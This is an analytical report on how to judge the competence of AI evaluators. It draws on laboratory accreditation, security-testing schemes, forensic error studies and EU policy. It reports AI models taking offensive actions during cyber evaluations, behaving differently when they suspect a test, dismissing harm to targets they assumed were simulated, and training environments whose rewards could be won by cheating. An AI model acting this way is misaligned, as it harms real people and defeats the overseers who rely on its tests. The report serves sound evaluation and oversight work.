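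Under the Code, external evaluators should have experience conducting model evaluations. Irregular and the government institute presumably have plenty, but it did not prevent the July incidents. This fits the hiring research, in which years of relevant experience barely predict performance.

These incidents don't show that the teams were poor. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and a company that never searches its transcripts will report none. Anthropic also had qualified security staff available, but nobody had assigned them to the problem. Earlier in the year it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it admits that this campaign missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

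Anthropic now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape from it under close human supervision. Testers are also asked to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another way. Their prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false. Most of these practices are easy to learn, but in early 2026 even a very experienced assessor might not have known to follow them.

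### Models that suspect they are being tested

Safety evaluations rest on the weakening assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit that used tools to read models' internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

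cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of transcripts, the team will observe misbehaviour in about 1.1% of them and underestimate the real rate by nearly half.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its victims are simulated may attack them more freely. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, which a lenient assessor might accept as an excuse, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said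 that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic tried a different method on one of its own incidents. Its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let Mythos 5 continue. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

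These are controlled experiments, which an engineer who has only run benchmarks may not think of. This change strengthens the case for having someone with research training on the team more than any other change in the job.

Reading transcripts may also reveal less than it used to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitors commonly read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Assessors who learned the work when that reasoning was a fairly reliable guide will have to become more suspicious of it, and even ten years of experience with older models wouldn't teach them to do so.

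### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are taking over some of the research. Anthropic had Claude train models on its own to score better on several public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Because the benchmarks already existed, Claude could try a method, check the score and try again.

Much safety research has no such score. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched researchers' preferences between proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. People still seem better at deciding what is worth measuring, but the gap is narrow and the number of proposals was small, so it is unsafe to plan on this lasting long.

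If agents write the tasks and run the tests, assessors will spend more of their day checking the agents' output. Assessors are already short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how the pace of development and soaring computing costs are putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models. That pressure tempts assessors to approve results without checking them carefully, and a strong research record may not stop them from doing so.

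Some evidence on this question comes from Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. Automated monitors had already flagged some flawed environments, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

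## How do other fields check that their assessors are competent?

People who rely on a test result usually can't check it without repeating the test. A water company can't tell from a report whether the chemist measured the lead correctly, and a jury can't tell whether an examiner matched a fingerprint correctly. Laboratories, security firms and forensic scientists have therefore developed ways to check the people who do the testing, and these rely less on degrees than one might expect.

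### Testing laboratories set their own requirements

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires each laboratory to write down the competence needed for every function that influences its results, covering "education, qualification, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience". It names no particular degree. A2LA, an American body that accredits laboratories, compares this to writing a job posting for each position. A laboratory may decide that a junior post needs no experience, but it has to record that decision. The rule also covers the staff who receive samples, because a good chemist can't correct for a mislabelled sample.

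The laboratory then has to select, train, supervise, authorise and monitor its staff, and keep records of each step. Authorisation means a named person may do a named task without oversight. The Code's list of qualifications has no equivalent. A2LA suggests that a laboratory might authorise someone after a month of training and two weeks of supervision, or after ten successful runs of a test in a row. The ten runs are better evidence because they show what the person can do, though someone who succeeds on only 80% of runs has an 11% chance of passing (0.8<sup>10</sup>).

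Laboratories keep monitoring staff after authorising them, because people forget procedures. Each laboratory chooses how often to check, perhaps once a year for ordinary work and every quarter for risky work. An accreditation body sends its own assessors to inspect the records. If the laboratory hasn't followed its procedures, the assessors report a nonconformity, which the laboratory must correct to keep its accreditation. Staff competence is among the ten areas where A2LA most often finds faults.

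This system lets each laboratory set its own competence requirements. A2LA tells laboratories that their process for choosing requirements can be "as vague or detailed as you want", provided that they apply it consistently. A laboratory could set low requirements, meet them and pass that part of the inspection. The main protection against this is to compare the laboratory's results with the correct answers.

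### How a proficiency test works

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends matching samples to many laboratories and scores the results they report. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are expected to compare their results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisers. They must make sure the samples are alike, so that differences in the results come from the laboratories, and guard against participants sharing answers.

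For measurements, the usual score is

z = (x − X)/σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers reasonable. Suppose a water sample contains 50 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 4. A laboratory that reports 61 gets a score of 2.75. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action, and anything in between is a warning. A competent laboratory whose errors follow a bell curve with that spread will fall outside the satisfactory range about 5% of the time, so one warning means little and several in a row mean a lot.

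The score is reliable only if the accepted value is accurate. An organiser who added the lead knows how much is there. Otherwise, the organiser may rely on an expert laboratory or on the participants' consensus. Consensus is risky because if most participants make the same mistake, the one that gets the answer right will receive the worst score.

The score does not depend on anyone's degree. But a laboratory that knows it is being tested may give the sample to its best analyst, and the result is then weak evidence of how well the colleague who does the routine work performs.

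### Security testers and the shrinking role of the degree

A body that certifies individuals follows ISO/IEC 17024, which requires it to describe the job, work out what competence the job needs, examine candidates, and set conditions for renewing or withdrawing the certificate. The standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results".

The ISO/IEC 19896 series applies this definition to people who test the security of IT products. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), drops education, experience and effectiveness from the elements of competence and keeps only knowledge and skills. The change followed comments from ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The new edition came out in November 2025, four months after the Code's drafters settled on a doctorate and three years of work among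 their indicative qualifications.

Degrees still have a place in the series, however. Its second part covers testers of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. The 2018 edition, which Europe adopted as CEN's *IT security techniques* (2023), required at least three years of relevant higher education or equivalent experience. ISO/IEC kept that wording in a 2024 draft of the new edition, and the edition it published in 2026 still has a "Tertiary education" heading, now under the knowledge that testers need. The drafters seem to no longer treat education as a part of competence, but they still accept it as evidence of knowledge.

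In a 2024 draft of the first part, ISO/IEC suggested measuring testers' skills more directly, through proficiency tests, training records that show whether the training worked, and feedback from colleagues already considered competent. The draft also had three levels of competence, from people who work under supervision to people who can work alone on a whole project and mentor others.

In the third part of the series, ISO/IEC explains that individual competence matters so much in security evaluation because evaluators have to design new tests for the particular product as well as apply standard ones. AI assessors also have to design new tests whenever a new model makes their old tasks too easy.

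### An exam, a module with planted faults and a points system

The American system for validating cryptographic modules applies these ideas. A company that wants a module validated has an accredited laboratory test it, and the laboratory sends a report to the validation programme run by the US and Canadian governments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accredits the laboratories. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the accreditation rules in detail, and NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP* has since updated some of its figures.

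| Check | Who does it | When | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam for each tester | An outside examination company | Every four years, or sooner if the standard changes | The person can test only with a certified tester present |
| Module with planted faults | The validation programme | Before accreditation, and later if the programme wishes | The laboratory doesn't get accredited, or has to correct its work |
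| Observation of each tester at work | A supervisor in the laboratory | Every year | The rules set no fixed penalty |
| Review of real test reports | The validation programme | At least two reports a year | Suspension at 12 penalty points in two years |

To be certified under NIST's Cryptographic Validation Program, testers only need to pass an exam. It covers six subjects, including physical security and the management of encryption keys. Laboratories register their own testers, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Validation Program (CVP) Certification Exam Information* (2016). Each laboratory needs at least two certified testers at all times and must report staff changes within 30 days. If a key person leaves and the laboratory has no immediate replacement, it may lose its accreditation for the affected tests.

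To test the whole laboratory's proficiency, the validation programme builds a module that breaks the standard in one or more places, and may deliberately leave its documentation incomplete. The laboratory has to find the faults, say which requirement each one violates, ask the sort of questions it would ask a real manufacturer and then submit a full report. Someone who had memorised the standard but never tested a module would probably struggle.

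Inspectors also question the staff together and watch how they interact to find out whether knowledge is spread across the team, which individual CVs can't show. At an AI company, a group interview could reveal that the engineers who run the tests never talk to the researchers who designed them.

Moore and colleagues expect testing staff to start with knowledge and skills such as those from a bachelor's degree in computer science or engineering, or with equivalent experience, which can include a professional certificate. Staff who have a bachelor's degree must still take the exam, and nobody needs a doctorate.

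The rules also allow a manufacturer to run its own laboratory, which makes them a useful precedent for internal evaluation teams. The laboratory must be organisationally independent of the rest of the company. It may not test a module if its staff designed, documented or built any part of the module, or had a vested interest in it. AI companies would find this demanding, because the engineers who know best how to get full performance out of a model are often the ones who trained it, and many employees hold shares whose value depends on its release.

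### Britain's scheme for penetration testers

A cryptographic module either meets a written requirement or doesn't, but penetration testers work with less certainty because they look for any way into a system and nobody has a complete list of its weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing* describes the scheme that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs for government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure.

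NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every team leader to hold a professional title at "Principal" level from the UK Cyber Security Council, and every team member to hold the lower "Practitioner" title. Both need security clearance. The standard lists no degree requirement. The scheme previously required approved exams, and the change to titles added non-technical skills to the assessment. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader requirements are changing* explains that the existing exams cover most of the technical part of the title.

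CREST, which sets some of the exams, tells title holders that they must also keep a technical certificate valid, because a title isn't permanent evidence of skill. Team leaders who didn't have the new title by 31 March 2025 could no longer work in the scheme until they got it, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*.

NCSC checks testers' work as well as their qualifications. According to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025), a firm that wants to join must submit two recent test reports by a proposed team leader. Once the firm has joined, its contracts must let it share reports on customers' systems with NCSC, and its technical lead must act on NCSC's feedback. Each team must have the right mix of expertise for the system it is testing, and its leader must be qualified in the relevant discipline. A firm that relies heavily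 on automated scanners without interpreting the output does not meet the standard.

A report shows whether the testers confirmed each vulnerability they found and explained its effect, but not what they missed. If a system has ten serious vulnerabilities and the team finds six, the report may still look excellent. The NCSC standard requires teams to test for all obvious vulnerabilities but doesn't set a minimum share they must find, and nobody could calculate that share for a real system.

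### Fingerprint examiners and measured error rates

Forensic examiners had certificates and long experience, but their profession hadn't measured their errors. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints and bite marks. It concluded that experience, certification and accreditation can't substitute for evidence of how often examiners reach the right answer. Its starkest case was bite marks, where board-certified examiners often couldn't agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

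PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners cases with known answers and count the mistakes, without following the examiners' reasoning. The best-known one is a 2011 study of fingerprint examiners by Bradford Ulery and colleagues. They recruited 169 examiners, most of them certified, with a median of ten years' experience. Each examiner compared about 100 of 744 pairs of prints. Each pair contained a latent print, the kind people leave on objects, and a clean print from a known finger. The non-matching pairs were difficult because the researchers had searched a very large police database for similar prints from different fingers.

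The examiners made a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different fingers and wrongly excluded 7.5% of pairs from the same finger. Only five examiners made any false matches, but 85% wrongly excluded at least one true match. The researchers compared different examiners' independent answers on the same pairs and found that a second opinion would have caught every false match and most of the false exclusions.

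These figures are better evidence of competence than a certificate could be, but they apply to the group rather than to each examiner. An examiner who saw 30 non-matching pairs and made no false match could still have a true error rate of up to about 10% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Showing that one person's rate is below 1% would take about 300 such pairs without a mistake. The participants also knew they were in a study, and may have been more careful than usual, or less careful because nobody's freedom was at stake.

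PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but warned that its error rate was higher than many jurors would expect. From Ulery's study, it calculated that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, after excluding inconclusive answers and allowing for chance. A smaller study by the Miami-Dade police gave an upper limit of 1 in 18, although some of those errors may have been clerical. In 2021 the US Justice Department disputed PCAST's view, arguing that black-box studies are not the only way to establish that a method is valid. Even so, a court can't know how often examiners make mistakes unless someone has measured it.

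Routine proficiency tests had not filled this gap. PCAST reported that many were too easy, and an easy test reveals almost nothing about competence because everyone passes and keeps their certificate. PCAST also reported that the head of a leading test supplier had said the profession preferred easy tests.

Degrees matter only for entry to the field. The main American body that certifies fingerprint examiners has accepted extra years of casework in place of a bachelor's degree, and an examiner's education doesn't count towards the result of a black-box study.

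Fingerprint examiners' pattern of errors would also be wrong for AI evaluation. They accept more missed matches to avoid false ones, which can send innocent people to prison. For a team testing whether a model can help build a weapon, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, and missing one dangerous capability in 13 would be a poor record.

### Do licences and certificates improve the work?

An error rate measures how well people perform, but not whether an exam or a licence improved their performance. Economists have studied this mostly for licences, which people need by law to practise, and the results are mixed.

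Stricter qualification rules often seem to make little difference. In 2000, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from American states with strict and lenient dentist licensing. Recruits from the strict states didn't have healthier teeth, though dentists there charged more. In 2008, Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger found that pupils of certified and uncertified teachers in New York made similar progress on average. The differences between teachers with the same certification status were much larger.

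Licensing seems to have improved midwifery. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that the midwife licensing laws American states introduced in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives had no formal training at that time, so a basic requirement could exclude or improve some very poor practice. Most applicants to an AI evaluation team already have technical training, so a basic requirement would achieve less.

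Bradley Gray and colleagues (2024) studied newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings from the doctors' training didn't predict deaths. Several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the exam, but death is a hard outcome to bias. The study is some of the best evidence that a well-made exam can identify better practitioners, and it counts against relying on a manager's opinion that an assessor is ready.

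Licensing can also keep capable people out of an occupation. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that it reduces the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%. If something similar happened in a field with 200 AI assessors, between 34 and 54 of them would be missing. Some would have done the job badly, but others would be capable people who couldn't spare the time or money. The security schemes have similar barriers. An independent tester without a laboratory may have no obvious route to the cryptography exam, and a foreign expert may find British security clearance hard to get.

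A voluntary certificate excludes fewer people than a licence, because employers can still hire someone without it. It becomes more like a licence if regulators or cautious legal departments start treating it as compulsory.

### Which of their conditions does AI evaluation meet?

These systems work best when the task stays the same for years. Lead in a water sample behaves as it did a decade ago, and a cryptography tester can go four years between exams because the standard rarely changes. Only some AI evaluation skills are this stable. Calculating what three successes in ten attempts can show, or checking that a test machine has no route to the internet, will probably be much the same in four years. Elicitation changes faster, so a four-year certificate in it would be out of date for most of that time.

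These checks also need cases with known answers. An organiser can add lead to water, plant a fault in a module or take two prints from the same finger. Parts of AI evaluation allow this too, since an organiser can deliberately misconfigure a target or collect transcripts with confirmed cheating. But the central question is the most that a new model can do, and nobody knows the answer. If every team gets a low score, they may all have reached the model's limit or all have missed the same technique.

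If organisers have to use the participants' consensus as the right answer, a small group makes that answer unreliable. With four teams, the uncertainty in the average is half as large as the spread between the teams. Groups could be small because few companies fall under the Code's rules, and not all of them would have separate specialists for each risk. If the organiser already knows the answer, even one team can take the test. Measuring the field's error rate would still take hundreds of judgements, though 60 teams judging five cases each would supply 300.

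Finally, someone outside the team has to see its work regularly and be able to stop it. AI evaluation partly meets this condition in Europe, where the AI Office receives Model Reports and can ask for more records. But the Code doesn't require internal teams to be accredited, so there is no accreditation to withdraw. The office can act against the company, but it may seldom do so because that is a heavy response to a weakness in one team.

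Penetration testing is the closest precedent, because testers also work on changing systems with no complete list of right answers. Britain set requirements for them that combined a practical qualification with a review of real reports, while accepting that neither could show how many weaknesses a team had missed.

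## Is there a verifiable standard for AI evaluators?

Microsoft argued in April 2025 that nobody had a standard for measuring whether an assessor is ready. Professional bodies, standards committees and governments have since published several documents that might supply one. To fill that gap, a standard would have to apply to the people who do the testing, cover capability and safety evaluations of the most advanced models, and measure how well those people perform. None of the documents does all three. The EU's AI Office is developing a scoring system that could come closer, but only for external evaluators.

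### Certificates for individuals

In 2025, ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification. They sit a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, AI operations and auditing techniques. The result is verifiable because anyone who marks the same exam gets the same score.

The credential is for a different job, though. An AI auditor at a bank might check who approved the lending model, whether anyone tested it for bias and how the bank handles complaints. This auditor isn't asked to find out whether a model can take over a network. A candidate could pass the exam without having set a token budget or read an agent's transcript. An exam can still identify the better practitioners, as the one for American hospital doctors did, but researchers learned this only by comparing exam scores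 with patients' deaths.

Britain's Institute of Science and Technology keeps a register of AI practitioners. To register someone, a professional body generally assesses their existing skills, knowledge and experience against its own standard. The assessment can be thorough, but "AI practitioner" covers many jobs. Someone who builds chatbots for an insurer might qualify for the register without knowing how to test a model on virology.

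According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it was hard to judge the quality of existing certifications in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body.

Practitioners have the same complaint. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that he feels sorry for clients because they can't tell which firms can do the work. People's LinkedIn profiles sound amazing, he says, "but have they ever really done any of this?" Brown would gain from a scheme that recognised established firms like his, but his account fits the government's.

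### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individuals, certify firms' processes, or accredit firms. It decided to start with individuals.

The government's main objections to certifying processes were cost, delay and rigidity. It cited a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which certification took six months to a year on average. Certificates also make it harder for a firm to change its methods, and can give the false impression that experts agree. The government also thought that firms' services varied too much for one set of accreditation requirements.

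The objection about delay is even stronger for frontier models. A company that applied in April 2026 to certify its method of running cyber tests might have received the certificate in October. By then, the July incidents would have shown that the usual precautions were inadequate.

The objection about false agreement also applies to certifying people, because an examiner has to know what good work looks like. The government seems to accept this, since it called an immediate professional standard potentially premature and set up a consortium to prepare for one. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that the consortium launched in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT, as chair. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that different assurance roles need, and map the information that assurance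 firms need from clients. A certification scheme would come later and probably start with AI auditing.

The government had already studied auditors' skills with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Auditors needed to understand AI's effects on society as well as technical compliance, and those in technical roles needed deeper knowledge of complex systems. Firms mostly trained their auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. An employer would therefore learn little from a certificate that only recorded attendance at these courses.

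The consortium is following the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, whose titles British penetration testers now need for government work. The council could rely on practical exams the industry already used, but AI evaluation has no obvious equivalent. Assessors of frontier models may have to wait years for a British certificate because AI auditors are due to be certified first.

### Standards for organisations

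ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. It covers the competence of the auditors who inspect those systems. UKAS is developing accreditation for these certifiers.

Under this arrangement, UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the company tests its own model. Neither outside body has to run an evaluation, so a company could hold a valid certificate even if its cyber team stopped every test run too early to see what the model could do.

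A group of auditors who intended to follow ISO/IEC 42006 still considered the question of qualifications open when they met in Seville in June 2025. Their statement, *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), which the compliance firm A-LIGN hosts, lists missing professional standards and "limited agreement on the qualifications required" among the gaps in their field.

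The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has produced a document much closer to frontier testing. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. For example, a provider may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

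The answer to that question is easy to verify but can miss conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that METR answered "No" for an assessment of Anthropic although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct because the evaluator didn't work there yet. The question also doesn't cover people who have just left the company or finished a consulting contract. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

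A competitor's stake in an evaluator raises a similar problem. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. But AEF-1's clause on control bans only control by the provider under test, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that clause.

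The clauses that Bak-Coleman criticises all concern independence, and an evaluator could satisfy them all and still be bad at evaluation. Stricter rules could make teams less competent if they excluded people with recent experience inside AI companies, who are likely to know the current tools. Requiring people to disclose their ties, rather than excluding them, avoids this problem. Bak-Coleman also describes a compromise from American cardiology, where an expert with a relevant tie may join the discussion of a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluation team might similarly let a former employee of the provider run tests but not sign the conclusion.

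The AI Evaluator Forum did address competence in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed after leaders of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. The letter asks companies to use several evaluation organisations, each with "deep relevant technical expertise", but "deep" expertise is as hard to measure as the Code's "significant" expertise. The letter's request that companies let evaluators report where their conclusions differ is more useful. If one team finds that a model can write a working exploit and another finds that it can't, the second team has probably missed something.

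*Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. It proposes that every report disclose both, along with details such as the auditors' access to the model and who reviewed the work. This would make credentials easier to check, but it wouldn't make them better evidence that assessors are ready.

Governments have concentrated on procedures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which has ten members including the EU, the UK and the US, published guidance for third-party evaluators in July. The guidance covers automated evaluations but not red-teaming (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), tests of agents or the interpretation of results. Good and mediocre assessors differ most on those three tasks.

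Some of the network's members have separately published advice on judgement. The AI Security Institute points to an essay by INESIA, France's evaluation institute, on what to do when time, computing power or expertise is short. INESIA recommends first working out how the result would affect a decision. This advice is sensible but would be difficult to turn into a verifiable requirement.

### What the EU asks of experts

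European standards for the AI Act mostly concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to include criteria for judging the competence of people who carry out conformity assessments, which check that a high-risk system meets the law. General-purpose models don't go through those assessments, so even good criteria would not apply directly to an AI company's evaluation team.

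The EU AI Act also sets criteria for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Members must have particular expertise in AI, be independent of every provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the Commission had appointed the panel's members.

These criteria matter for evaluation because the Commission can appoint outside experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to test a model on its behalf, and under the Act those experts must meet the same three criteria. None of the three mentions a degree. They are also less precise than the Code's list for internal teams, because two officials may well disagree about whether a candidate is diligent. The experts who check a company's evaluation could therefore be chosen by a vaguer standard than the company's own staff.

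The AI Office is trying to set more exact requirements for the external evaluators that companies hire. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says evaluators should have domain expertise and the skills to run evaluations of systemic risk. Participants liked the proposal but wanted parts of the scoring clarified, and they suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The office describes the workshop report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

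A score could be verifiable without showing readiness. Any official could count an evaluator's published evaluations and give one point for each, but this is the point method, which predicted job performance poorly in the hiring research. If the office instead gave points for finding faults it had planted in a test, the score would measure performance.

The AI Office did not yet have a scoring system when it had to judge evaluators for the workshop. It chose participants for their demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations and for the "quality of thought leadership" they had shown. These criteria were reasonable for a workshop, where a poor choice does little harm, but they would be a weak basis for deciding whose test of a dangerous model to trust.

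### Proposals to accredit evaluators

Several proposals would have an organisation decide who may evaluate. In 2025, researchers at Oxford suggested nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation. They use the criteria to find capable organisations first and then suitable ones. This order helps with the common problem that the company that built the model may be the most capable tester but also have the largest conflict of interest. However, the criteria apply to those who develop evaluations, who may not be the ones who run them.

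AI companies have favoured a looser arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm results, add independence and supplement their own expertise. A company that decides when outside help is appropriate usually also decides who is good enough to give it. As under Microsoft's proposal, a weak team would be badly placed to make either decision.

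Accreditation would move that judgement to a body with no stake in the result. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect bias when the firm under test pays its assessor, so an accreditor has to make sure everyone follows the same rules. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system.

However, an accreditor needs criteria to inspect against, and Brown also says that no hard standard defines sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, says she works out what "good" means with every client. One carmaker worried that its AI system would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered that, so her team had to devise a test. An accreditor could check that she documented the test and had no financial stake in the carmaker. But it would need an agreed account of good evaluation practice to judge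 whether the test was any good.

Some proposals would have outsiders audit the AI company as well as its models. Auditors would then need to understand how a company makes decisions and handles incidents, so a standard for model evaluators would cover only part of their work.

### From good evaluations to good evaluators

Researchers have made more progress on what a good evaluation looks like. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) searched for papers that propose evaluation practices and found that 52 of 748 candidates met their criteria. Two reviewers extracted and classified 730 recommendations. Their agreement was around 0.87 to 0.90 for the simpler categories, where 1 is perfect.

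A group called Evals-Consensus then used public consultation and the Delphi method to find out which practices people supported. In a Delphi study, participants rate proposals separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings and then rate them again. Answering separately gives well-known participants less influence than they would have in a meeting. Four groups of stakeholders endorsed 27 of the 32 candidate practices. According to the AI Evaluation Digest, the resulting guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

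Agreement on 27 of 32 practices across four groups is impressive in such a young field and weakens the argument that evaluation is too unsettled for any standard. But a Delphi study measures agreement, not whether evaluations that follow the practices are more accurate. The participants may all have missed the same problem, as laboratories can when an organiser takes their consensus as the right answer.

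A company or regulator also cannot use a standard for evaluations to determine who can carry them out, partly because an inspector applies the standard to finished work, while a company has to choose its assessors before they start. Even if the inspector uses the standard to find a serious fault after the model's release, the public may already have been exposed to the risk.

Another reason is that a team can follow good practice unskilfully. If the standard requires a team to record its computing budget, a team that sets the budget too low still complies by writing it down. A skilled reader could spot the problem, but the team may not have known about it.

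Even a sound evaluation is limited evidence about the people who produced it. A contractor may have built the difficult part, the team's usual scaffolding may have happened to suit the model, or the best engineer may have since left. Judging the assessors would require seeing what each of them contributed and how they did on more than one evaluation.

The reporting practices are the easiest to verify because software can check many of them. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that does this and applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the published record of a result lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce it. Where both a company and an outsider had reported results, the companies had provided none of these settings and the outsiders had provided 16.6% of them.

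One team's results can seldom be compared with another's either. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different settings could explain much of that, so a reader can't tell from the scores which team did better work.

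### How much of Microsoft's claim still holds

| Document or scheme | Applies to | Frontier capability and safety evaluation? | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AI audit credential | People | No | Knowledge, by exam |
| Institute of Science and Technology's register | People | Not specifically | Existing skills and experience |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations | No | Ability to certify management systems |
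| AEF-1 | Organisations and their staff | Yes | Mainly the conditions for independence |
| International network's guidance | Procedures | Automated tests only | How evaluators run a test |
| AI Act's criteria for experts | People | Yes, if the Commission appoints them to test a model | Expertise, independence and diligence, with no set measure |
| AI Office's scoring system | External evaluators | Yes | Qualification and independence, still in development |
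| Evals-Consensus guidance | Procedures | AI evaluation in general | Quality of evaluations and reports |

AI evaluation now has some verifiable standards. An outsider can confirm that someone passed ISACA's exam, check an evaluator's answers on the AEF-1 form, or run software over a published result to see which settings are missing.

Microsoft's narrower claim, that no standard measures an assessor's readiness, still holds. The schemes for individuals certify people for other jobs or rely on past records, and the documents closest to frontier testing cover independence and procedure. There is currently no recognised test of whether an engineer can get full performance out of a new model or spot cheating in its transcripts.

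The gap in standards is wider for internal evaluation teams than for external ones. AEF-1 and the AI Office's scoring system both apply to external evaluators, and a company's own employees could never meet the independence requirements. If the AI Office finishes its system, it will be able to judge a company's outside consultants more precisely than it can judge the employees who do most of the testing.

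## What could a rule ask for in place of a degree?

Microsoft wanted to wait for verifiable standards for evaluation teams but didn't propose any. A rule-maker has at least four options. It could require companies to name an authorised person for every stage of an evaluation. It could also test their teams on an evaluation with hidden faults, have several teams measure the same model, or check the finished evaluation regardless of who did it.

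### A name for every stage

A skills matrix is a table that the company fills in before an evaluation begins. It has a row for each stage, from defining the threat to writing the conclusion, and each row names someone the company has authorised to do that work. Part of the matrix for a cyber evaluation might look like this:

| Stage | Authorised person | Evidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building targets | Engineer A, with B as deputy | Ten targets in a row reset fully between runs | When the testing software changes |
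| Elicitation | C | Matched the best published score for the previous model | When the next model arrives |
| Scoring rule | A and penetration tester D | Rejected all five false successes in a trial | After six months |
| Reading transcripts | E | Found 9 of 10 cheating runs among 40 | After six months |

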